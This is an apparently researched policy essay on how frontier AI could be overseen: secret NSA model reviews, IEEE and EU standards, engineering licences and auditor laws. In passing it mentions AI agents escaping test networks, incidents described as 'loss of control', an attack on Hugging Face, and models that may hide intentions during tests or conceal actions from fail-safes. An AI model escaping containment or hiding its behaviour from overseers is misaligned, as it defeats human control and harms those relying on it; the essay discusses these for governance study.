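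The NSA had also kept a watch list of Americans whose communications it looked for, including opponents of the Vietnam War. Documents declassified in 2013 show that the list included Martin Luther King and Church himself, and that an internal NSA history called the programme "disreputable if not outright illegal". The agency had experts and lawyers, but nobody outside it had both the knowledge and the authority to object.

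The telegrams are an uncomfortable precedent for the AI framework, which also relies on voluntary cooperation between an intelligence agency and a few companies. A company's consent protects the company, but not necessarily the public. However, testing an AI model need not involve anyone's private messages, and the president announced the AI review in a public order.

Congress responded by creating permanent intelligence committees in both chambers. A 1978 law also set up a special court to approve surveillance inside the United States for intelligence purposes.

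### What the 2013 disclosures added

In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, including the numbers and times but not the contents. The programme was already subject to oversight. The special court had approved it repeatedly since 2006, and the intelligence committees had received briefings. In 2009, the court learned that the NSA had broken its rules by checking incoming records against a list of numbers, most of which did not meet the required standard of suspicion.

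So the secret controls could find violations, but they were a poor way to challenge the programme itself. The court usually heard only the government's side. At an open hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong but could not lawfully explain why.

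The ordinary courts could do little while the facts were secret. A few months before the leak, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA was likely to intercept their communications. Once the telephone programme was public, an appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorised it. Congress voted to end the bulk collection the following month.

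### The same controls applied to AI

Congress can already learn about frontier models in secret. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions in April 2026, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). Intelligence agencies must keep the congressional committees that oversee them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, but it is unclear whether testing an American company's product counts as an intelligence activity.

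An episode in June suggests that such briefings do little to help the public. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, Anthropic's Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official later said in Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) that the model had found certain weaknesses within hours, but that this did not mean that it could exploit them in that time. The difference matters a great deal for judging how dangerous the model is, but the NSA declined to comment, so outsiders could not tell which account was closer to the truth.

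Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can read classified files, interview staff and report to Congress. The NSA has one. If a developer suspected that the agency had designated its model for improper reasons, the inspector general could compare the decision with the test results. The office could then make recommendations, but it could not overturn the designation. It is also open to political pressure. In January 2025, Trump dismissed inspectors general at more than a dozen agencies, including the Pentagon. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

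Hickok's point about the GAO is correct but less serious than it sounds, because Congress can ask the GAO to study a federal programme whether or not an executive order mentions it. However, the GAO cannot sue for records that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, which weakens its oversight.

### What an intelligence agency may do to an American company

American law limits the power of intelligence agencies to coerce domestic companies. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the Central Intelligence Agency any "police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers". The National Security Agency has no general power to license, fine or inspect AI developers. Executive Order 12333, which has governed intelligence work since 1981, restricts what the agencies may collect about "United States persons", a term that covers most American corporations.

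The same order allows agencies to collect information with the consent of the person concerned, so a developer could choose to hand over its model. If the developer refused, the government, including the NSA, would generally need an order from the special court to search its servers for intelligence purposes. The court would have to find probable cause to believe that the company was acting for a foreign power.

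The president cannot remove these limits just by making the framework compulsory. As De Mooy explains, an executive order can create new duties and penalties only if it uses powers Congress has already granted. The most likely source of those powers is the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used to make AI developers report information to the Commerce Department.

Any binding order would therefore probably come from a civilian department, which protects companies from direct orders by the NSA but could make responsibility hard to trace. For example, the Commerce Department might restrict a model because of a secret NSA finding. The company would then be arguing with a department that had not done the tests, about evidence the company could not see.

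### Political misuse

Critics worry most about a case outside the NSA's review. On 12 June, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, which led the company to suspend two models worldwide, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). The government had already blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to allow military use of its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems*. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, cites this dispute as a reason not to take the administration's good faith for granted.

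The government said it was responding to a potential security issue, and it may have been. More than 100 cybersecurity experts disagreed with the response and told the government that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". No public evidence shows that the NSA has designated or spared a model for political reasons. But outsiders could not tell an honest designation from a vindictive one, so secrecy also deprives the NSA of a way to rebut a false accusation.

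Favouritism is a less obvious risk. De Mooy reports that by August roughly 100 organisations had been approved for early access under unpublished criteria. A software company with early access can repair its products, or build new ones, before its rivals have seen the model. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that groups on the left and right want the framework published, and that the government largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the rules.

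What makes political interference harder, whichever body runs the review, is a written record that someone outside the chain of command can examine.

### Would other governments accept the verdicts?

Hickok expects very few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them. Ropes & Gray says foreign developers who submit a model to an American intelligence agency may face objections from their own governments.

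A case from cryptography supports this doubt. In 2018, the International Organization for Standardization rejected two ciphers, Simon and Speck, that the NSA had designed for small devices. Experts from allied countries, including Germany and Japan, had opposed them, partly because of Snowden's disclosures and partly because the NSA had not explained its design choices well enough.

On the other hand, about 30 countries recognise one another's security certificates under the Common Criteria, the scheme that replaced the Orange Book. The NSA manages the American part. Accredited private laboratories test products against published criteria, and the agreement covers only fairly modest levels of assurance. Foreign governments will apparently accept certificates from a scheme the NSA runs if they do not have to rely on them for their most sensitive systems and can read the criteria, which they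 cannot do with the AI benchmark.

### Which parts need to be secret?

Much of the dispute becomes easier to resolve if one asks what an attacker or an evasive developer could do with each piece of information.

| Information | What publication would give away | Does it need to be secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and simulated networks | How to train for the test, and which attacks it misses | Yes |
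| Intelligence about foreign attackers | Sources and methods | Yes |
| Software flaws that a model finds | A way into systems that still have the flaw | Until most users have repaired it |
| Names of trusted partners | Possible targets, and developers' customer lists | Some may |
| Criteria for choosing partners | Very little | No |
| Existence of a threshold and the kinds of skill it covers | A general idea of what concerns the government | No |
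| Number of models reviewed, time taken and outcomes | Perhaps which company took part | No |
| Legal basis and route of appeal | Nothing useful to an attacker | No |

Export controls have long worked this way. De Mooy notes that the government published thresholds for encryption and computing hardware, such as key lengths and processor performance, but classified its methods of assessment. Cyber skill is harder to express as a number. An earlier federal rule for AI set a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, which a developer can calculate in advance. But later refinement can make a model more dangerous without pushing it over the threshold. De Mooy would use such a public threshold only to tell developers when to expect a review, and would base the verdict on classified tests.

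Publishing yearly totals would also be a modest step. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence already publishes the approximate number of foreign targets under one of the country's main surveillance laws, which was 268,590 in 2023. If it can do that without endangering its sources, it can probably reveal, for example, that the NSA reviewed seven AI models and designated four. With so few leading developers, outsiders might guess which models those were, but most of the companies announce their releases anyway.

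An agency can also allow appeals without giving up secrecy. When the NSA reviewed cryptography papers in the 1980s, authors could take a disagreement to a committee of five. De Mooy wants developers to receive written reasons, with only narrow redactions, and to be able to appeal to a different government authority. Suppose the NSA designates a model because it took over a simulated hospital network in six of ten attempts. The agency could disclose that result without describing the network. The developer might then show that the model had exploited a flaw in the test during four of those attempts, and people with security clearances could decide whether those four should count. Such an appeal could well change the outcome, since the choice of scoring rule can change a model's measured ability by a large factor.

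The Federation of American Scientists proposes a check before the designation. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would provide independent assessments, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. However, the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres and already pays for much of their work, so they could resist pressure from a developer more easily than pressure from the Pentagon.

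## What can IEEE and similar bodies require of AI developers?

IEEE publishes its rules and lets anyone attend the meetings where its committees draft standards, so the main objections to the NSA's secret judgements do not apply to it. Its weakness is that its standards are voluntary unless something else makes them binding.

### How IEEE makes a standard

The IEEE Standards Association takes each standards project through five stages. Its *IEEE Standards Development Process* (2022) gives typical durations for the two longest.

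1. A standards committee, usually part of one of IEEE's technical societies, submits a request that explains the project's scope, purpose and need. If the association's Standards Board approves it, the committee has four years to finish, though it can ask for more time.
2. A working group writes the draft, which takes from six months to more than three years.
3. A ballot group votes on the draft and comments on it, and the working group revises the text and answers the comments. This takes from six months to more than a year. Outsiders can comment during a 60-day public review.
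4. The Standards Board checks that everyone followed the procedure and votes on whether to publish.
5. The standard stays active for ten years. To revise it sooner, a committee starts again with a new request.

A fast IEEE standards project takes a little over a year, and a slow one takes more than four. For very new technologies, IEEE offers "trial-use" standards, which expire after three years, but these have to go through the same ballot as other standards.

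Each IEEE standards project uses one of two voting methods. Under the individual method, each participant has one vote and must rely on their own qualifications and experience, even if an employer is paying for their time. Under the entity method, companies, universities and government agencies each have one vote, and IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* allow their representatives to vote as the entity instructs. The NSA could in principle join an entity-method project, where it would be one voter among many.

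IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* sets ballot rules to prevent capture by one industry. At least 75% of the ballot group must return a vote, fewer than 30% of those may abstain, and at least 75% of the yes and no votes must be in favour. No single interest category, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the group.

Suppose 80 people vote on a standard for containing AI agents during tests. AI developers could hold at most 26 of the places. If all 26 object and give reasons, and everyone else approves, the draft gets 54 votes, or 67.5%, and fails. The cap prevents an industry from passing a standard alone but lets a united industry block one. The Standards Board can merge the votes of participants who dominate a project into a single vote, but developers who sincerely think a draft is bad may not be dominating the project.

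Wide participation is also not guaranteed. An article in the trade publication Megaproject complains that its authors' colleagues submitted 79 comments on a company-voted standard for power lines, while the only other voter to comment submitted one.

Taking part in standards work costs a company little. A 2024 edition of the *IEEE Standards Association Operations Manual* lists annual dues of $66 for IEEE members, $297 for other individuals, and between $4,200 and $16,000 for organisations. Individuals can join a working group without paying a membership fee, and companies may help pay for meetings. The experts' time is a larger burden than the fees, and a company can assign an engineer to a four-year project much more easily than a small charity can.

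### From principles to certificates

IEEE's main work on the ethics of AI began with *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of recommendations published in draft in 2016 and 2017 and as a first edition in 2019. The drafts had a chapter on AGI and superintelligence, which warned that it might be difficult to add safety to a very capable system later. The first edition dropped that chapter and concentrated on subjects such as well-being, personal data and accountability.

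The 7000 series of standards grew out of the same initiative. IEEE 7000 describes a process for identifying ethical concerns while designing a system. Others cover transparency (7001), data privacy (7002), algorithmic bias (7003) and fail-safe design (7009). Many of these standards focus more on what a developer should consider and document than on how well the finished system must perform.

IEEE also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, in which trained assessors examine a product's transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. A developer whose product passes can display a certification mark. Certification is voluntary, so a company that expects to fail can choose not to apply.

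### What a developer must do under IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 applies to all kinds of autonomous systems, from robot toys to chatbots. IEEE began work on it in late 2016 and accepted the final text in December 2021. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), written by members of the project, describes the draft.

IEEE 7001 defines transparency as passing on honest information about the causes of a system's actions, in a form the recipient can understand. It covers five groups of recipients: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5, and an assessor decides whether the system has the feature required at a given level.

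As an example, the table below lists the requirements for accident investigators. The second column gives the draft's levels for robots, and the third applies them to an AI agent that manages a hospital network.

| Level | Robot | AI agent in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the surroundings before and during an accident | A recording of activity on the network around the agent |
| 2 | A dated log of sensor readings, user commands and movements | A dated log of the data it read, its instructions and the commands it ran |
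| 3 | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions | The same log in a standard format, with the plans it chose |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | The reasons for choosing each plan |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log | Software that replays what the agent did |

The developer of the hospital agent would first assess the ethical risks to decide which level each group needs. It would then build the required features, collect evidence that they work, and report a level for each group. In a fictional example from Winfield and colleagues, the maker of a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals chooses level 3 for accident investigators because the robot has only a few behaviours and does not learn.

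The minimum is much lower. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. For a robot's users, level 1 is a manual explaining how the robot behaves. Winfield and colleagues therefore say it would be misleading to call a system "compliant" without giving its level for each group.

The score measures only how much people can find out about a system, not how much harm the system can do. The hospital agent could break into another hospital's network and still have level 5 for accident investigators, provided its developer had supplied good logs and the software to read them.

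Level 4 is also hard to apply to language models, because the reason a model gives for an action can be plausible without matching the process that produced the action. The working group knew that neural networks would be difficult to explain, but Winfield and colleagues argue that an assessment is worthwhile if it exposes such gaps. They have a point, because good logs would help investigators after incidents like those of July 2026.

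### Dangerous capabilities and loss of control

The working group for IEEE 7001 chose to leave AGI for a later revision. IEEE 7009, on fail-safe design, comes closer to addressing loss of control. But a fail-safe works only if something detects the failure, and an AI agent that hides what it is doing makes detection harder. None of the 7000-series standards sets a threshold for skill at hacking or designing pathogens, or specifies when a developer should stop training a model. A separate IEEE project, P3395, concerns safeguards and controls for AI models and might eventually cover some of this.

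No frontier developer is known to have claimed that its models conform to IEEE 7001 or 7009. A company could use a standard without announcing it, but companies tend to publicise certificates. In January 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Auditors for that standard check the company's procedures but do not test its models for dangerous capabilities.

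The makeup of the committees may partly explain why IEEE's standards barely address frontier models. The 2021 paper on IEEE 7001 had 13 authors, who worked at universities, the Japanese electronics company NEC, a financial company and small consultancies. None listed a frontier developer as an employer. They were well qualified to write about robots and transparency, but if a technology's builders know it best, these authors have less authority on frontier models.

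### How a voluntary standard gains force

The simplest way to make a standard binding is to write it into a contract. A hospital could refuse to buy an AI agent unless the developer promises that its logs will reach level 3 for accident investigators, and sue if they do not. This works best for large customers, since a small clinic usually has to accept the seller's terms.

Governments are among the largest customers. A 1995 US law directs federal agencies to use consensus standards where practical, including in purchasing, and IEEE 3119 is a standard for buying AI systems. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* notes that a later law makes NIST the federal lead on AI standards, so an IEEE standard would probably need NIST's support to spread through the government.

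Courts can use a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, but following common practice is not always enough to avoid liability. In a 1932 case about the tugboat *T. J. Hooper*, a federal appeals court held a company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, even though few tugs carried them. Similarly, a developer whose AI agent damaged a hospital network could be held liable even if it had complied with a standard.

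Standards have the most force when the law requires them. American nuclear regulations already make some IEEE standards binding on reactors. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they incorporate national and international standards, but it does not specify which ones to follow.

### The European test

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves much of the technical detail to documents called harmonised standards. These standards are voluntary, but if a company follows one that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

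CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, write most of these standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. The Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) reports that the committee's participants come from more than 20 countries and include companies, researchers, consumer groups and charities. Commission officials attend but do not draft the standards. The Commission reviews each finished standard and decides whether to give it legal effect by citing it.

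The standards are late. In May 2023, the Commission asked for them by April 2025, and it later moved the deadline to August 2026. The first major one, EN 18286 on quality management, was adopted on 12 July 2026, more than 14 months after the original deadline. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October as the date it took effect. An adopted standard creates the presumption of conformity only after it is cited in the Official Journal.

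The EU's experience weakens the argument that standards are faster than legislation. The AI Act took about 39 months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to publication. EN 18286 took about 38 months from the Commission's request to adoption, even though JTC 21 had already existed for two years when the request came.

In its presentation to the Council, the committee attributed the delay to technical complexity, the need for consensus and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. Smith, who writes about AI standards, adds that regulators wanted standards in areas where no accepted practice existed yet. He points out that delays are common in Europe, where the revision of a cement standard has been under way for more than a decade.

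In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up standards development by skipping the final vote on drafts that did well in public consultation and leaving any comments for the next version. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. The law firm CMS reports that critics thought a smaller drafting group and compressed steps would weaken consensus, which is one of the main reasons for using a standards body.

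The delay also affected the law. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start once standards and other guidance were available, with final deadlines in case these took too long. The law that followed, the Digital Omnibus on AI, set fixed dates instead. The National Law Review reported that it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus moved the duties for uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

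The missing standards were a central reason for the postponement, but not the only one. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act High-Risk Rules Timeline Fractures* also mentions member states' difficulty in setting up regulators, and the Commission wanted to reduce the burden on business. The law could have applied without the standards, since companies could have shown compliance in other ways. Those ways would have been more complicated and expensive, as Smith explains, and legislators chose to spare companies the trouble.

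If public duties have to wait for a private committee, companies that dislike them have less reason to hurry. There is no good evidence that anyone on JTC 21 stalled deliberately, but outsiders would have struggled to tell. According to the AI Standards Hub, following the committee's work used to require insider access or piecing together fragments of minutes. The European Ombudsman has dealt with a complaint about the committee's transparency and its mix of experts.

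The EU's harmonised standards under development concern high-risk systems, while developers of general-purpose models, including frontier models, have a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts wrote the code in about nine months, and its safety chapter covers loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. Following the code does not bring the presumption of conformity, but the AI Act lets the Commission demand information from these developers, evaluate their models and impose fines. The code was faster to write than the harmonised standards and more relevant to the gravest risks, and its force comes from the Commission's powers.

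### Expertise without power

A standards body cannot inspect a developer, stop a release or impose a fine. IEEE can discipline its own members under its code of ethics, but a company that trains frontier models need not employ any members. IEEE does not interpret its standards, and its Standards Board hears appeals only about procedure. If a hospital and a developer disagreed about whether the explanations of decisions in an agent's log were good enough for level 4, a court, regulator or arbitrator would have to decide.

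Dependence on companies' staff is harder to avoid. Few people outside the leading developers have contained hundreds of capable agents during a test, so a committee on containment would need those developers' engineers. IEEE requires participants to disclose their employers and who pays for their participation. This helps others notice conflicts of interest, but the committee would still have few independent experts to draw on.

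IEEE's procedure still has advantages over the NSA's review. A working group has to explain in writing why it rejected a voter's comment, and anyone materially harmed by a standard can appeal on procedural grounds. A developer that disagrees with an NSA designation has neither safeguard. An open committee may also notice problems that matter little to an intelligence agency, such as whether hospital staff can understand an agent's warnings.

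These strengths are most useful for setting requirements that many companies can share and that do not change with every new model, such as how to log an agent's actions, isolate a test network or report an incident. The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 could be a starting point for such a standard. A list of dangerous capabilities would be a poor choice because it could be out of date before voting on the standard ended.

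### IEEE under American law

IEEE has members in more than 160 countries, but it is incorporated in New York. In mid-May 2019, the US Commerce Department restricted American companies' technology sales to Huawei and 68 of its affiliates. Another rule on dealings with Huawei mentioned IEEE by name.

IEEE responded by telling its journal editors not to use Huawei employees as peer reviewers. Reviewers read unpublished manuscripts, and IEEE feared that sending these to Huawei staff might break export law. According to Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts*, IEEE confirmed the restriction on 29 May. SiliconIndia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers* reports that the China Computer Federation said the next day that it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division.

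The US government clarified on 31 May that the rules did not apply to peer review, and IEEE lifted the restriction within days. IEEE's president wrote in *A message from the IEEE President* (Moura, 2019) that the society had to obey the law, both American and foreign. He later explained in The Institute's *IEEE President's Column* that Huawei's employees had remained free to attend conferences, publish papers and help write standards.

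The restriction was brief and narrow, but IEEE could not have kept Huawei's reviewers if the government had not allowed it. Its standards work was unaffected largely because it was open to everyone. A committee on frontier AI might need to discuss details that cannot be made public, such as how an agent escaped from a test network or which attacks a safeguard misses. If it met in private, it could face the same export rules that worried IEEE in 2019, and the American government could have a say in which foreign engineers took part.

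## Could AI developers or their auditors be licensed as engineers are?

IEEE's standards describe how to build and document a system, but nobody loses the right to work for ignoring them. A licence gives a profession more control over its members, because an engineer who approves a dangerous bridge can lose the right to approve another. The National Society of Professional Engineers sought a similar arrangement for AI development when it asked for a licensed engineer with authority to reject a project's methods.

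### How an engineering licence works

In the United States, state boards license engineers. Engineering societies lobby for licensing laws and help to write exams, but they do not grant licences. The usual route has four steps:

1. Earn a degree from an accredited engineering programme.
2. Pass the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, which covers mathematics, science and basic engineering.
3. Work for about four years under licensed engineers.
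4. Pass a second exam in one branch, such as civil or electrical engineering.

A licensed engineer stamps a drawing with a personal seal to certify that they did or supervised the work and take responsibility for it. Building authorities generally reject unsealed structural plans for large buildings, so an engineer can delay a project by refusing to stamp its plans. The employer can look for another engineer who will stamp them, but that engineer would also be risking their licence.

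An engineer who seals drawings is held responsible for them, as the 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City shows. In the original design, both walkways hung from the same long rods. The steel fabricator proposed shorter rods, with the lower walkway hanging from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineers approved the change without calculating its effect, and 114 people died. Missouri later revoked the licences of the engineer who had sealed the drawings and the project engineer who worked under him.

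Most American engineers never need a licence, because state laws usually exempt people who work on their employer's products or facilities. The reasoning is that a manufacturer already answers for its products, whereas someone who hires a consulting engineer must rely on that engineer's competence. The exemption covers most engineers who design cars, computers and software.

Legislatures can narrow the exemption after an accident. In September 2018, a gas company in Massachusetts replaced an old main without moving the sensors that controlled the pressure. The sensors detected falling pressure in the disused pipe, so the system pumped more gas into the pipes still in use. The resulting explosions and fires killed one person and damaged more than 100 buildings. No licensed engineer had reviewed the plans, and the law did not require it. By the end of the year, Massachusetts had made a licensed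 engineer's approval compulsory for such work, following a recommendation from federal investigators.

### Texas, ACM and an exam that few people took

In June 1998, the Texas board became the first in the United States to recognise software engineering as a separate branch for licensing. No software exam existed yet, so applicants qualified through long experience and references.

In May 1999, the council of ACM, the main society for computer scientists, declared that licensing software engineers was premature and would not make software more reliable. ACM and the IEEE Computer Society had spent several years trying to establish software engineering as a profession, and they had a joint committee overseeing a guide to the knowledge it required. ACM left the committee in 2000 because it thought the work had become too closely identified with licensing. The IEEE Computer Society continued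 the guide.

A national exam followed in 2013. IEEE-USA, the IEEE Computer Society, the Texas board and the National Society of Professional Engineers developed it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES, the association of state licensing boards that ran the exam, announced in 2018 that the April 2019 sitting would be the last.

Probably somewhat over 100 people took the NCEES software engineering exam, although accounts often give the number as 81. NCEES counted 81 candidates over five sittings and listed the 19 people registered for April 2018 separately. *NCEES ending software engineering discipline exam*, a notice from Florida's engineering board (FBPE), also treats the 2018 sitting as still to come. The 81 therefore seem to be the candidates from 2013 to 2017, about 16 a year. Either total is tiny for an occupation with more than a million members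 in the United States.

IEEE-USA blamed part of the shortage on the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, which candidates had to pass first and which many competent software engineers had the wrong background for. The exam was surely an obstacle, but the exemption for industry probably mattered more, because a programmer at a software company could spend years qualifying for a licence that the job did not require. The low turnout shows that few people wanted a voluntary credential, but it is not good evidence about what a compulsory licence would do.

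In Canada, the professional associations themselves license engineers and protect the title "engineer". Alberta's association took the software company Jobber to court for calling unlicensed staff "software engineers". Technology executives complained that such restrictions made it harder to compete with American companies for recruits. In November 2023, a judge refused the association an injunction, finding that Jobber's use of the title did not imply that its staff held engineering licences. The province then changed the law to let software workers use the title freely. Despite its wide legal powers, the association could not enforce a restriction that employers, workers and eventually legislators saw no reason to respect.

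### Do ACM's objections apply to frontier AI?

ACM opposed licences mainly because it believed that nobody had agreed on a body of knowledge that would reliably produce good software, and that an exam therefore could not separate safe practitioners from dangerous ones. David Parnas, a computer scientist who supported licensing in Canada, disagreed. He thought that the fundamentals of sound software design lasted much longer than particular tools, and that examiners could test practitioners on those fundamentals.

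ACM's argument is stronger for some parts of frontier AI work than for others. Researchers do not know how to tell whether a model is hiding its intentions during a test, so an examiner could not write a good question about it. But a licence limited to containment could test things that engineers already know how to do, such as isolating a test network, limiting an agent's credentials, recording its commands and shutting it down. These skills matter because configuration errors contributed to the incidents at UK AISI and Irregular in July 2026.

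ACM also worried that a licence would give the public false confidence, a concern at least as serious for AI. A hospital told that a licensed engineer approved a model may think the model is safe, although the engineer may have approved only the network on which the developer tested it. If a licence covered only such limited work, its title would need to make that clear.

The objection to the general engineering exam is easier to answer, because the exam for a new licence would not have to cover chemistry or the forces on a beam. The objection that licensing would burden ordinary programmers is also easier to answer. ACM was considering an occupation that included people who wrote games and payroll systems as well as software for medical devices. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a law could require each of them to have a few licensed people approve specific decisions,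 and exempt all other programmers.

But there are so few companies that an exam for people who contain frontier AI agents might never have 50 first-time candidates in a sitting, and NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than that in two consecutive sittings. A compulsory licence would at least guarantee some candidates. Independent examiners would be as hard to find as independent members for a standards committee on containment.

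Experience would be hard to define. Texas could ask its early applicants in 1998 for a long record because people had been writing software for decades. A frontier AI engineer might have to show experience of a technology that had changed radically in the previous three years. Engineers usually need four years of supervised practice, which is longer than most frontier models stay in use.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson, specialists in safety-critical software who worked on the question for ACM, doubted in 2002 that the model of a professional engineer suited software at all. One engineer can check and seal the plans for a bridge, but hundreds of people may contribute to a frontier model, and its behaviour comes mostly from training, so its faults can't be found in a plan. An engineer can reasonably take responsibility for a test network but not for everything a model might do.

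Personal responsibility still has an advantage over penalties for companies. California has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, which the state's attorney general called one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A large company can treat damages as a cost of doing business. A licensing board would ask who approved the test, and that person could not pass the penalty on to shareholders. The risk is that a company would make a junior engineer sign off on the test and let the executives who set the schedule escape blame. A law could reduce this risk by requiring whoever signs off to have authority to stop the test, as Massachusetts in effect gave its gas engineers authority over construction plans.

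### Does a code of ethics work without a licence?

Some supporters of professional bodies hope that a shared code of ethics would influence developers even without licences. ACM has had such a code for decades and revised it in 2018. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested its effect that year in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*

Researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant read 11 short scenarios that posed an ethical problem at work and chose how to respond. The researchers told one group to consider ACM's code of ethics when deciding, and found no observable effect on its answers compared with those of a control group.

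The study could have missed a small effect. If about half of the 168 participants were in each group, a difference of ten percentage points on a single yes-or-no question would usually have been too small to distinguish from chance. Reading a code once is also a weak version of belonging to a profession, in which people learn the rules from colleagues over years. The participants' decisions were imaginary, so they had nothing to lose by choosing well. This makes the result more discouraging, because a developer who objects to a real release may anger a manager or lose a bonus.

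Unlike a code alone, a licence changes those incentives. The Hyatt engineers lost their licences, whereas ACM can only expel a member, who can keep working in the same job. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against licensing, but it is a good reason not to expect much from asking AI developers to sign a pledge.

### Four ways to appoint an AI auditor

American legislators have so far shown more interest in the auditors of AI developers than in the developers' own engineers. Illinois, California and the White House all adopted arrangements for outside auditors between July and September 2026.

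The Illinois law, SB 315, is the only one that makes audits compulsory. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and up to $3 million for each later one.

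California's SB 813, passed in September, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organisations", auditors whose expertise in AI risk the agency has recognised. The law does not require developers to hire one, and the office of the senator who wrote it calls the framework voluntary (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Developers have an incentive to do so, however, because a developer sued over harm from its AI can cite an audit that followed a recognised standard. The court must treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

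The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. A pure capability test, such as measuring how well a model hacks, probably doesn't count as such an audit.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises to have an outside "auditor or evaluator" assess whether its controls and monitoring work as intended. In December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

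| Scheme | Who sets the auditor's qualifications? | Who pays? | What may the auditor see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The law, in general terms; the developer judges who meets them | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules |
| California SB 813 | A state agency, after consulting working groups | Usually the developer, at market rates | Whatever the developer agrees to show |
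| California AB 1405 | Auditors must have suitable skills, but take no exam; the agency may add standards | Usually the developer | Whatever the developer agrees to show; the report must list gaps |
| White House accord | Each company | The company | Whatever the company agrees to show |

### Who pays and who chooses

In all four schemes, the developer chooses its auditor and will normally pay for the audit. Illinois and SB 813 forbid payments that depend on the result, and Illinois also bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. These rules prevent the crudest conflict of interest, but they do not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

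AB 1405 has more detailed rules on independence. An auditor may not assess its own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the developer in the past 12 months. An earlier version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the company. The final version only stops individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while the audit is under way, so an auditor who hopes to work for a frontier developer could write a favourable report and apply as soon as the audit ends.

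The rule against assessing one's own work could matter a great deal in AI, because the best evaluators often help developers fix what they find. OpenAI has appointed four outside groups for the first stage of its assessments: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that Goodfire will analyse models during training to help debug them, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This work is useful, but Goodfire would be a poor choice to certify any safeguard it had helped design.

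### What the auditors can see

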